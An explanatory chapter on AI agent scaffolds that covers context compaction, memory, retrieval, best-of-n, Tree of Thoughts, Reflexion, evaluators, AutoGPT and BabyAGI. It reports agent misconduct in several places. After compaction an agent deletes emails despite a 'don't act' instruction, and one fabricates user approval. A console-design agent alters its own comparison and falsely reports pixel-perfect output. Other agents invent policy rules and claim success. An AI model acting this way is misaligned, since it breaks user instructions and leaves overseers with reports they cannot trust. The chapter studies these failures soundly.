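*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tests how agents perform when there is more to read but the task stays the same. The researchers adapted 15 office tasks that use simulated email, calendars, databases and online shops. In one, the agent must collect a student's final exam dates from a course website and emails, then enter them in a spreadsheet. A program can add any number of courses, announcements and irrelevant emails without changing the instructions. The researchers measured the size of each environment by running scripted tool calls and counting the tokens in all the output an agent would need to read.

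They created five versions of every task at each of seven sizes, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, and ran the models in a ReAct loop. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded for some of the models:

| Model | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
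| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Many failures came from stopping too early. In a shop with more than 200 products, one agent fetched the first 100, found none that met the criteria and finished without looking at the rest. Other agents lost track of details. One retrieved a vibration reading of 1.61 from a database but wrote 2.46 in its code. Another changed the column names in a file despite instructions not to.

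The benchmark doesn't completely isolate the effect of context length, because larger environments also take more work. Opus 4.5 averaged 21 tool calls in the smallest environments and 94 in the largest. Its window was only 200,000 tokens, so the scaffold had to drop the oldest text. Gemini 3 Flash didn't have that problem, because its window holds about a million tokens and its trajectories in the largest environments averaged only 142,000. It still failed more than four fifths of the time. Its tool output averaged about 138,000 tokens, a little over half of what the environments contained, so it probably often stopped before it had seen everything it needed.

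### Truncation and clearing old results

Truncation, the crudest way to shorten a context, drops the oldest text regardless of its importance. It requires no extra computation, but it can remove text the agent still needs. Most scaffolds protect the system prompt and the original task, but not instructions the user gives later. The agent may also have to repeat work. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, whose context windows hold 200,000 and 130,000 tokens, made more tool calls than the other models largely because they had to retrieve information that the scaffold had cut.

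A scaffold can also remove the most recent messages. Claude Code lets the user return to an earlier message, which removes everything after it from the context. If the agent reads five files and then tries a fix that fails, Anthropic's *Using Claude Code* recommends going back to just after the file reads and adding a sentence about what didn't work. The file contents stay in the context, but the only record there of the failed attempt is what the user writes.

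Tool output is a natural target for removal because it usually makes up most of an agent's context and the model can often fetch it again. A scaffold can remove an old result but keep the call, so the model can still see that it read a file, for example. In the 2024 SWE-agent experiments, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of tasks when the scaffold reduced all but the last five observations to one line each, and 15.0% when it kept them all. Some results can't be recovered, though, such as an error that no longer occurs or a web page that has since changed. A model may also rely on a vague description of a result in its own earlier text instead of fetching the original again.

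Scaffolds can clear old reasoning in the same way. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes an API that automatically removed the model's reasoning from earlier turns but required current reasoning to be kept while the model was waiting for a tool result. Without that reasoning, the model would receive the result with no record of why it had called the tool.

### Compaction and a forgotten instruction

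Compaction can preserve something from every part of the history, but the model has to write the summary without knowing what it will need later. Anthropic gives the example of a long debugging session that is automatically compacted, after which the user asks for a fix to another warning from earlier in the session. The summary may have left that warning out because the session was mostly about something else. The model also writes the summary when the context is longest, when context rot is likely to be worst. Users can reduce the problem by compacting earlier and specifying what to keep.

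Instructions about how to do a task are especially easy to lose during compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an experiment based on a real incident. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that an OpenClaw agent had started deleting emails from an inbox despite an instruction to confirm before acting. The agent had reportedly just compacted its context.

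In the experiment, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b managed an inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens in total. It had tools to list, read, send and delete emails. The user asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, and added "don't act until I tell you to". The scaffold did not block the delete tool, so compliance depended entirely on the model.

The agent began by listing emails, and a script kept telling it to continue. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced it with a summary. In one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails and didn't mention the need for approval. The script then told the agent to continue, and the agent deleted ten emails.

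None of the 100 sessions included a deletion before compaction, but 30 did afterwards. The summary kept the constraint in 25 sessions and omitted it in 75. Deletions occurred in 28 of the sessions without the constraint (37%) and 2 of those with it (8%). These rates are uncertain because the 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases. When the user repeated the constraint after compaction, 13 sessions still included deletions. In one of them, the model wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email.

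Wang and colleagues then tested several models and methods on 15 constraints inserted into long conversations. On average, only 17% survived. One reason is that summaries hardly get longer when there is more to summarise. In one set of tests, gpt-oss-120b's summaries averaged 672 tokens for a history of 10,000 tokens and 857 for a history of 100,000. Position also matters. With one compaction prompt, 36% of constraints at the start of the history survived, compared with 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. Marking a constraint as important or repeating it helped somewhat.

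A better solution is to store constraints separately from the summary. The researchers had a small model read each user message, copy any lasting instruction to a list and attach that list to every summary. This preserved at least 90% of constraints and raised compliance from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The compliance test offered two options per question, so 54% was barely better than guessing. The small model reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a constraint that appears in a file or a tool result.

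### Memory outside the context

A scaffold can also store text outside the context and bring parts of it back later. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential version of this when the standard GPT-4 had a window of 8,192 tokens. It borrowed the idea from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk.

MemGPT divides the window into fixed instructions, a short block of notes that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages that begins with a summary of older ones. Outside the window, it keeps a database of all past messages and a store for longer documents. The model saves, searches and retrieves text through tool calls. When the context reaches about 70% of the window, the scaffold inserts a warning so that the model can save what it needs. When the window is full, the scaffold removes about half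 of its contents and updates the summary. The removed messages stay in the database, where the model can find them again if it searches for the right thing. On questions about earlier conversations, GPT-4 scored 32.1% when it had only a summary of them and 92.5% with MemGPT.

Current coding agents use a similar arrangement with ordinary files. An agent can write down its plan, test results and the approaches that failed, then read the file again after a compaction. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a feature that lets Codex keep notes across context windows instead of repeatedly compressing everything into one summary. Codex can also search earlier windows for a requirement or test result that the notes left out.

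Notes can contain mistakes, which the model will treat as facts in later steps. Rewriting the notes can make this worse. *MemGPT* includes the old summary in the input for the new one, so an error can persist through many updates after the original text has left the window. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* argues that general lessons degrade in a related way when a model keeps revising them from its experience. Keeping the original records, as Codex does, at least makes it possible to check the notes against them.

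### Choosing what to bring back

When the stored text is too long for the model to read in full, the agent has to select parts of it. A common method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The scaffold divides its documents or memories into passages and computes an embedding for each. It then computes an embedding for a query and retrieves the passages whose embeddings are most similar. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Early versions of AutoGPT used this kind of memory.

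Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) combined similarity with two other criteria in *Generative Agents*, a simulation of a small town with 25 characters. Each character had a growing list of memories, such as things it had seen or said. Before each model call, the scaffold ranked them:

**score = recency + importance + relevance**

The scaffold scored each of a character's memories on recency, importance and relevance. Recency started at 1 and fell by 0.5% for every simulated hour since the character last retrieved the memory, so it was about 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. A language model rated importance from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up). Relevance was the cosine similarity between the memory and the current situation. The scaffold rescaled all three scores to run from 0 to 1 and put the highest-scoring memories in the prompt.

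Suppose a character is planning a dinner. A week-old memory that a guest is allergic to nuts might score 0.4 for recency, 0.8 for importance and 0.9 for relevance, a total of 2.1. The character's memory of brushing its teeth an hour ago might score 1.0, 0.0 and 0.1, a total of 1.1. The allergy memory ranks higher, though it would have ranked lower on recency alone.

Similarity search doesn't always return the text an agent needs. In the inbox experiment, the agent would probably have searched its memory for something like "newsletters and promotions". The instruction not to act without permission has little in common with that query, so a search could easily miss it. An importance score would help only if the model had rated the instruction highly. Retrieval also works poorly for questions about a whole collection, such as how many emails mention a refund, because the answer may depend on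 hundreds of passages. When a fact has changed, the old and new versions are about equally similar to the query, so the scaffold may return both.

A model can avoid some of these problems by searching with code. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long input as a variable in a Python session instead of putting it in the prompt. The model receives the question and can write code to look at the first few lines, search for a word or split the text into parts. Its code can also call a language model on any part and combine the answers. To count refund requests, it could loop over every email, have a second model classify each one and add up the results. The researchers report that this handles inputs up to about 100 times longer than the model's context window. The method depends on the model writing a good search. If it searches only for "refund", it will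 miss an email that asks for "my money back".

Scaffolds can apply the same principle to instructions. Guo and colleagues call this progressive skill disclosure. A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of task, such as filling in a company's expense forms. The prompt contains only each skill's name and a short description, and the model loads the rest through a tool call. With 50 skills of 3,000 tokens each, loading everything would take 150,000 tokens. Loading only a 100-token description of each takes 5,000, plus 3,000 for each skill the model opens. The model may not open a skill if the description doesn't make clear that it applies, so rules that always apply, such as a ban on deleting emails, belong in the main prompt.

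### Sub-agents with a clean context

A sub-agent can keep the main context from filling up because it works in its own context and returns only a result. For example, if the main agent needs to know how a program handles passwords, a sub-agent could read 30 files of 2,000 tokens each and return a 500-token report. The main context would then be 59,500 tokens shorter than if the main agent had read the files itself, so over the next 50 steps the main agent would read almost 3 million fewer tokens.

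The main agent loses everything that the sub-agent's report leaves out. It may not be able to determine whether the sub-agent read all 30 files or stopped after ten, and a detail omitted as irrelevant might have mattered to the larger task. Anthropic suggests asking whether the agent will need the tool output again or only the conclusion. The sub-agent also starts with an empty context and has only the information the main agent gives it, so a user's constraint can be lost at this step, just as it can in a summary.

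### How the techniques compare

Zeng and colleagues tested several of these techniques in environments of 128,000 tokens. They also tried telling the model after each tool call how much of its context window remained, and letting it call tools from inside code, much as in CodeAct. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded:

| Technique | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
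| None | 10.7% | 21.3% | 38.7% |
| Clearing old tool results | 12.0% | 24.0% | 40.0% |
| Clearing old reasoning | 12.0% | 28.0% | 37.3% |
| Compaction | 13.3% | 24.0% | 36.0% |
| Reporting the remaining space | 4.0% | 33.3% | 41.3% |
| Memory files | 8.0% | 30.7% | 44.0% |
| Calling tools from code | 24.0% | 30.7% | 49.3% |

Each percentage comes from about 75 runs, so a difference of a few points means little. The evidence is strongest for calling tools from code, which raised all three scores by at least 9 points. It also shortened trajectories by a quarter to almost a half, because long intermediate results never entered the context. Code also makes it easy to loop through every page of a shop's catalogue instead of stopping after the first.

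The experiment is a weak test of clearing and compaction. For Gemini and GPT-5.2, these started only when the context reached 200,000 tokens, but without them the two models' trajectories averaged 101,000 and 141,000 tokens, so in many runs they would never have started. DeepSeek had a lower threshold of 100,000 tokens. Compaction let it continue far beyond its context window, with trajectories averaging almost 1.5 million tokens, but it succeeded only slightly more often.

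More features can also make an agent worse. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 34.0% of runs in the basic loop and 49.3% with Anthropic's system for calling tools from code, but only 26.7% in the Claude Agent scaffold, which offers compaction, search and sub-agents. On tasks involving the course website, Opus launched many sub-agents to collect quiz and assignment information but didn't give them the tools to access it. The sub-agents returned nothing useful, and their reports took up space in the main context. Opus then had to do the work itself, and as the context grew, it made up some of the quiz and assignment details.

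The gap between 34.0% and 26.7% is five or six runs, so the scaffold may not have lowered the success rate in general. The trajectories are better evidence, because they show how a feature meant to save context can waste it when the model misuses the feature. Later models may have less trouble. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of sub-agents, and sometimes more than a thousand.

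## Search, self-criticism and outside checks

A scaffold can use more computation on a task by having the model make several attempts, explore alternatives step by step or revise its own work. Each method needs a way to judge the attempts. Self-consistency uses a majority vote, which works only for short answers that a program can compare. A scaffold can instead use a program such as a test suite, the model that did the work, or a second model.

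### Best-of-n selection

In best-of-n selection, the model makes n attempts and a verifier picks one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 - p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

**1 - (1 - p)ⁿ**

With p = 0.2 and n = 10, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 - 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. But the user wants one result, and an attempt picked at random succeeds only 20% of the time. Reaching 89% requires a verifier that always picks a successful attempt when there is one.

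The formula also overestimates the success rate across a whole set of tasks, because some are much harder than others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which had an average success rate of 27% per attempt on 128 mathematics problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer 96% of the time. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

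A model can solve many more tasks when it is allowed repeated attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran a DeepSeek model on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the software benchmark SWE-bench. The model solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. The 56% counts every task for which at least one attempt was correct, but a developer fixing a new bug usually has no complete set of tests to identify the correct attempt.

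### Verifiers that make mistakes

Suppose a verifier accepts correct attempts with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and the verifier accepts it, right or wrong, with probability s = τp + f(1 - p). If the scaffold picks at random among the accepted attempts, Iyengar shows that it returns a correct one with probability

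**(a/s) × (1 - (1 - s)ⁿ)**

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all, which approaches 1 as n grows. The first is the share of accepted attempts that are correct, and more attempts don't change it. The table compares a perfect verifier with one that accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones:

| Success rate per attempt | Verifier | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Unlimited attempts |
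|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Perfect | 20% | 89% | 100% |
| 20% | Imperfect | 18% | 66% | 69% |
| 2% | Perfect | 2% | 18% | 100% |
| 2% | Imperfect | 2% | 11% | 16% |

The imperfect verifier is equally accurate in both cases, but on the harder task so many attempts are wrong that most of the ones it accepts are wrong too.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that real tests can accept wrong solutions. The researchers used the tests from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, as the verifier, then checked the accepted solutions with a much larger set of tests. Weaker models' accepted solutions were wrong more often. Some models could therefore never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made. When the researchers also subtracted points for returning a wrong solution, the best number of attempts was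 often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero.

Using more judges doesn't necessarily help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that at least six of eight language models accepted the same wrong answer in a third of cases on MATH-500. A majority vote makes selection worse if it raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for correct ones. For example, suppose half of the answers are correct, and a single judge accepts 90% of those and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 75% of the accepted answers are correct. If a majority of several judges accepts 95% of the correct answers and 36% of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls to 73%. Voting among real judges made selection worse on MATH-500 but not on the science questions in GPQA.

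Proof checkers are the main exception. A proof checker rejects invalid proofs, so more attempts can only help, provided the formal statement means what the user intended.

### Tree of Thoughts

Best-of-n judges only finished attempts. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, had the model judge partial solutions too, so that the scaffold could drop bad ones early. A simplified version of their search looks like this:

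```
search(state):
    if state is complete:
        return state
    candidates = propose(state)            # model suggests next steps
    for c in candidates, best first:
        if score(c) is high enough:        # model judges each one
            result = search(c)             # expand
            if result is not empty:
                return result
    return empty                           # backtrack
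```

Depth-first search follows one path until it fails, then returns to an earlier state. Breadth-first search expands several partial solutions at once and keeps only the best few after each step.

The researchers used breadth-first search for the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, a good first step is 13 - 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 - 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. Adding 4 and 9 first leaves 10, 13 and 13, which can't make 24. GPT-4 proposed steps and rated each resulting set of numbers three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The scaffold kept the five best sets at each of three steps.

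On 100 fairly hard games, the results were:

| Method | Games solved | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% | n/a |
| Vote among 100 chains | 9% | n/a |
| Best of 100 chains, with a perfect verifier | 49% | $0.47 |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one set per step | 45% | n/a |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five sets per step | 74% | $0.74 |

About 60% of the single chains had already failed after the first step. A single chain can't go back, so after a wrong step such as 4 + 9, the remaining steps can't reach a solution.

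The perfect verifier in the third row is realistic for this game, since a short program can check whether an equation makes 24. Tree of Thoughts cost 57% more than those 100 chains but solved about 50% more games. It helped less on ordinary school mathematics, where it raised GPT-4's score on 100 problems from 86% to 90%.

The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 mattered more for proposing steps or for scoring them. When GPT-4 proposed the steps and the weaker GPT-3.5 scored them, the system solved 64% of games. With the roles reversed, it solved 31%. The weaker model was good enough for scoring here, probably because few numbers are left to check after each step.

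Judging partial solutions was harder in small crosswords, where the researchers used depth-first search. The system got 60% of words right, compared with 16% for chain-of-thought prompting and 20% for a version that could not backtrack. But GPT-4 sometimes rated a correct partial solution as impossible because it didn't recognise a rare word. For example, it treated "agend", an old form of "agendum", as a misspelling of "agenda". The scaffold then abandoned the branch that contained the solution.

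### Reflexion: learning from a failed attempt

A failed attempt can also contain information that helps with the next one. In *Reflexion* (2023), Shinn, Berman and colleagues used this in a four-step loop:

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator judges the attempt.
3. If it failed, the model reads the trajectory and the evaluator's result, and writes a short lesson.
4. The scaffold adds the lesson to the context and starts the task again.

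The scaffold keeps up to three lessons, and the model's weights don't change.

In one task from ALFWorld, the simulated household used to test ReAct, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It took the mug from desk 1 and then looked for a lamp elsewhere, although desk 1 had one. After the run failed, the model wrote that it should find the lamp on desk 1 first and then the mug, and the second attempt succeeded.

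The type of feedback differed between tests:

| Test | Feedback | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Whether the task is complete, plus a rule that detects loops and long runs | about 75% | 97% |
| HotpotQA (GPT-4 with ReAct) | Whether the answer matches the answer key | 39% | 51% |
| HumanEval, Python | Tests written by the model | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| MBPP, Python | Tests written by the model | 80.1% | 77.1% |

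On ALFWorld, the agent without Reflexion could also restart failed tasks, so the gain came from the lessons and not just from extra attempts. The gain took up to 12 attempts per task. In the shopping game WebShop, the lessons were unhelpful, and the researchers stopped after four attempts without improvement.

Reflexion helped on HumanEval but hurt on MBPP, another set of short programming problems, because the model's own tests were less reliable on MBPP. Of the solutions that passed those tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% were wrong on MBPP. The agent submitted these wrong solutions without trying again.

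Shinn and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, using 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and the full method solved 68%. With tests but no written lessons, the score was 60%, the same as GPT-4 alone. With lessons but no tests, it fell to 52%, because the agent couldn't tell when its code was already right and kept making harmful edits. Each 8-point difference is only four problems, so this is weak evidence, but later experiments found the same failure on a larger scale.

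### Self-correction without feedback

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) criticized experiments, like Reflexion's on HotpotQA, that use the answer key, which a real user doesn't have, to decide when the model should stop revising. The loop stops as soon as the model is right, so it can never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. On a multiple-choice question, learning that an answer is wrong also eliminates an option.

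The researchers asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, for up to two rounds:

| Model and test | First answer | Reviewed, with the key | Reviewed twice, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |

Without the answer key, reviewing made every score worse. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer, but when it changed one, it was more likely to turn a correct answer into a wrong one than the reverse. Debate between copies of the model did not replace feedback either. With nine responses, debate gave 83.0% accuracy on GSM8K, while a simple vote among nine independent responses gave 88.2%.

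The objection applies only to part of Reflexion. In ALFWorld, the feedback came from the environment. Running code against tests also gives the model information it didn't have when it wrote the code, even if it wrote the tests itself.

Reasoning models often check and revise their work before answering. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that adding a separate correction step to such models brought only marginal gains. However, one of its main examples was DeepSeek-V3, which most researchers would not class as a reasoning model.

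*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, including law essays and mathematics, each graded against a checklist of about ten criteria. When models had to find their own mistakes, they barely improved over five rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 percentage points, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When the scaffold listed the criteria that an answer had failed, most large models reached over 90%, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%. These high scores are partly a product of the set-up, since the feedback came from the checklist used for grading. But they still suggest that the models had more trouble finding mistakes than fixing them.

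More recent results are better, especially where checking is easy. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models logic puzzles in which they had to find true and false values that satisfy a formula. Such values are hard to find, but a model can check them one condition at a time. Reviewing its answers raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it didn't change any correct answers to wrong ones. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model corrected 12.75% of its answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong. Gemini 3 Pro gained only 3 points on the puzzles and 1 on the questions, as it had already solved most of them.

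The claim that models can't correct themselves no longer holds as a general rule, but they still need something to check their work against, and agents often lack this when they finish a task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked coding agents to estimate their chance of success before the work, after it and in an adversarial review. The agents, based on GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded on 22% to 35% of tasks, and all of them overestimated their chances.

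One cause may be that agents get much better feedback on whether code runs than on whether it does what the user needs. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), agents wrote code to carry out tasks in business software. The software returned an error for a wrong field name but not for a violation of company policy. One agent invented a rule that damaged LED boards must go in the fridge and wrote working code to put them there. The agents almost always reported success, whether or not they had completed the task.

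### A separate evaluator

Anthropic's March 2026 post *Harness design for long-running application development* describes a scaffold in which one agent does the work and another judges it. Anthropic's engineers had found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was obviously mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can settle whether a layout is good. A separate evaluator was also too generous towards AI-generated work, but making it sceptical was much easier than making an agent critical of its own output.

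*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) provides some independent evidence that models favour work presented as their own. All ten models tested gave higher scores to text labelled as their own than to text labelled as another model's. A scaffold can avoid this particular bias by leaving out the label.

Anthropic's scaffold used three agents: a planner, a generator and an evaluator. The planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a detailed specification. The generator wrote the software one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed on what the finished feature should do and how to test it.

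The evaluator then used the application through a browser and checked its database and its interfaces to other programs. It graded functionality, visual design, code quality and completeness. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults. For example, the evaluator found that a tool meant to fill a rectangle with tiles placed them only where the user started and stopped dragging.

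The engineers compared this scaffold with a single agent by asking each to build a program for making retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full scaffold took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games didn't respond to the player's input. The full scaffold's games were playable, though a character could overlap with a platform and a wall blocked part of a level.

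This was only one run of each, and the full scaffold also had a planner and far more time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's value. Early versions of the evaluator found real faults, dismissed them as minor and approved the software anyway. Over several rounds, an engineer compared the evaluator's decisions with their own and rewrote its prompt.

Some parts of the scaffold became unnecessary as models improved. An earlier version regularly cleared the context and started a fresh agent, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as the context filled. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the engineers removed the resets. With Opus 4.6, they also removed the sprints and moved the evaluation to the end of each build. They kept the planner, because without it the generator built simpler applications.

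They also kept the evaluator, but only for tasks that the model couldn't reliably complete alone. For one such task, the simplified scaffold built a music production program in just under four hours. The evaluator found that users couldn't move audio clips along the timeline, and that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. Its three rounds cost $10.39 of the $124.70 total, or about 8%, which seems well worth it for a build of this size.

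### Passing a check without doing the task

A weak verifier does more harm when an agent is trying to pass it. In the leap-year example, the only failing test was for the year 2000. An agent could add a special case for that year, and all 42 tests would pass, but the program would still be wrong about 2400. A scaffold that retries until the tests pass will accept such a fix, whether or not the model was trying to cheat.

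*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, running in a scaffold called openJiuwen, had to design the hardware for a simple game console. The console's video output had to match a reference image exactly, but the agent couldn't see that image, so it wrote its own software model of the console and compared the design's output with the software model's.

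The agent removed most of the differences with real repairs. To eliminate the rest, it changed the comparison, matching frame 40 of the design's output against frame 60 of its own model. This brought the number of mismatched pixels to zero, and the agent reported that the output was pixel-perfect. The benchmark's hidden check found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440 and scored the output zero. With another scaffold, the same language model fixed the remaining defect and passed.

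The run doesn't show whether the model was trying to deceive anyone, but either way, a scaffold that relied on the agent's own check would have accepted the design. Of 45 failed runs with the same model and scaffold, 35 ended with a report, and in every report the agent stated that it had verified all the requirements.

Asking the agent designing the console to check again didn't solve the problem. The agent spent seven more turns on it, used the same faulty comparison and reached the same conclusion. Li and colleagues suggest giving agents criteria that they can check, where the task allows it. But an agent can satisfy those criteria without doing the task, so a scaffold should also keep some tests that the agent can neither see nor edit.

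## AutoGPT and BabyAGI: agents that write their own next steps

Most of the agents described so far start with a specific task, such as fixing a failing test. AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two open-source programs from the spring of 2023, started with a broad goal, such as running a business, and left the language model to work out the tasks. Both became famous within weeks, but AutoGPT's users soon reported expensive runs that made no progress. The code of both programs is short and public, so readers can trace many of their failures to particular design choices.

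Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of the software company Significant Gravitas, published AutoGPT on March 30, 2023 (Kahn, 2023, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*), a few weeks after GPT-4 came out. It collected 44,000 stars on GitHub in seven days, according to *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023). AutoGPT's *Introduction* describes the concept as letting a language model decide what to do "over and over" while the program feeds the results back into the prompt, which is the ordinary agent loop. The new part was mostly AutoGPT's prompt, which told the model to act without the user's help.

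### AutoGPT's prompt

*Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a 2023 post on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces the full prompt for an agent that writes stories:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Role | Story-GPT, an AI that writes stories autonomously and makes its decisions without the user |
| Goals | Write a short story about flowers |
| Constraints | Save important information to files, because short-term memory holds only 4,000 words; think about similar events to recall past ones; no user assistance; use only the listed commands |
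| Commands | Twenty, including web search, reading and writing files, running Python, generating images, tweeting, starting helper agents, doing nothing and declaring the task complete |
| Resources | Internet access, long-term memory, helper agents that run on GPT-3.5, file output |
| Self-evaluation | Review your actions, criticise your overall behaviour, reflect on past decisions, and take as few steps as possible |
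| Reply format | JSON with fixed fields |

The user didn't have to write the role or the goals. In an example from Grootendorst's *Decoding Auto-GPT*, the user asks for a vegan chocolate recipe, and GPT-4 turns the request into a description of an agent called RecipeGPT with a list of goals.

The odd advice about similar events relates to AutoGPT's memory. The scaffold stored each reply and its result as an embedding, then searched for stored text similar to the current conversation. If the model wrote about an event similar to an earlier one, the search was more likely to find the stored text about the earlier one.

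Abid's *Duplicate from aliabid94/AutoGPT* is a copy of an early version of AutoGPT. The scaffold put the fixed prompt first, then the retrieved memories and recent messages, and finally a sentence telling the model to choose its next command. According to a comment in the code, this sentence came last because the material in between could distract the model from its task.

Each reply had to contain a thought, the reasoning behind it, a plan, a criticism, a short summary for the user and one command. The command came last, so the model produced it with the rest of the reply already in its context. This is essentially ReAct with extra fields. According to the forum post, removing the reasoning field caused problems, but the criticism field was probably unnecessary. In one reply that Xiao reproduces, the criticism field contains only "None".

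### Two turns of a story

The forum post's author acted as the scaffold, passing prompts to GPT-4 by hand. GPT-4's first reply gave a seven-step plan: research flowers and their meanings, generate ideas, choose one and outline it, write a draft, edit it, generate a cover image, and send the story and image to the user in a tweet. The plan probably used a tweet because the prompt had no command for messaging the user. The reply's criticism field contained a reminder to avoid plagiarism and clichés, and its command was a web search for types of flowers and their meanings.

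The search returned the meanings of seven kinds of rose, such as purity for white and jealousy for yellow. The prompt for the second turn included this list. GPT-4 removed the research step from its plan and output a command to start a helper agent called Idea Generator, which was to write a one-sentence summary of a story about flowers.

Later in the run, another helper rated eight story ideas. Only one, about a botanist who finds a rare orchid, scored 5. GPT-4 wrote a program to find the highest score instead of choosing that idea directly, and submitted the program with the `evaluate_code` command. The post's author objected that this command only asks a language model to guess the program's output, so it wastes a call. A real Python interpreter would have rejected the program anyway, because apostrophes in several of its sentences ended the strings early.

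### Continuous mode and the end of a run

By default, AutoGPT showed the user each command and waited for approval before running it. Typing `y` approved the command, `y -5` approved the next five, and `n` ended the program. The scaffold passed any other text to the model as feedback. The prompt ruled out user assistance even though the user was approving commands and could give feedback.

Continuous mode skipped this check. In AutoGPT's user guide, the developers recommend against using it, because the agent might "run forever" or do things the user would not have approved. The user could set a maximum number of steps or stop the program from the keyboard.

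The agent could reach only the files in its own workspace folder, and it couldn't run shell commands unless the user changed a setting. If the model tried to run one without that change, the setting blocked the command, and the scaffold returned a refusal that ended by telling the model not to bypass the restriction.

AutoGPT's agent could end its own run by calling the `task_complete` command with a reason. The program then shut down, as *technical dive into autogpt* explains. The scaffold didn't check whether the agent had met the goal, so a run could end too early or, in continuous mode, not at all.

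### BabyAGI's three prompts

Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, noticed people using ChatGPT as a startup "co-founder" and wanted to automate the whole process. A friend called the resulting prototype BabyAGI, after artificial general intelligence (AGI). Nakajima (2023) writes in *babyagi* that the pared-down version had 105 lines of code.

BabyAGI keeps its plan in a queue, a list from which the program always takes the first item. It makes three model calls for every task:

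```
tasks = ["Make a todo list"]
repeat:
    task = remove the first item from tasks
    result = model(execute: objective, earlier tasks, task)
    save result
    tasks = tasks + model(create: objective, task, result, tasks)
    tasks = model(prioritise: objective, tasks)
```

The first prompt tells the model to perform the task. The second asks it to use the result to create new tasks that don't overlap with those in the queue. The third asks it to put the queue in order without removing anything.

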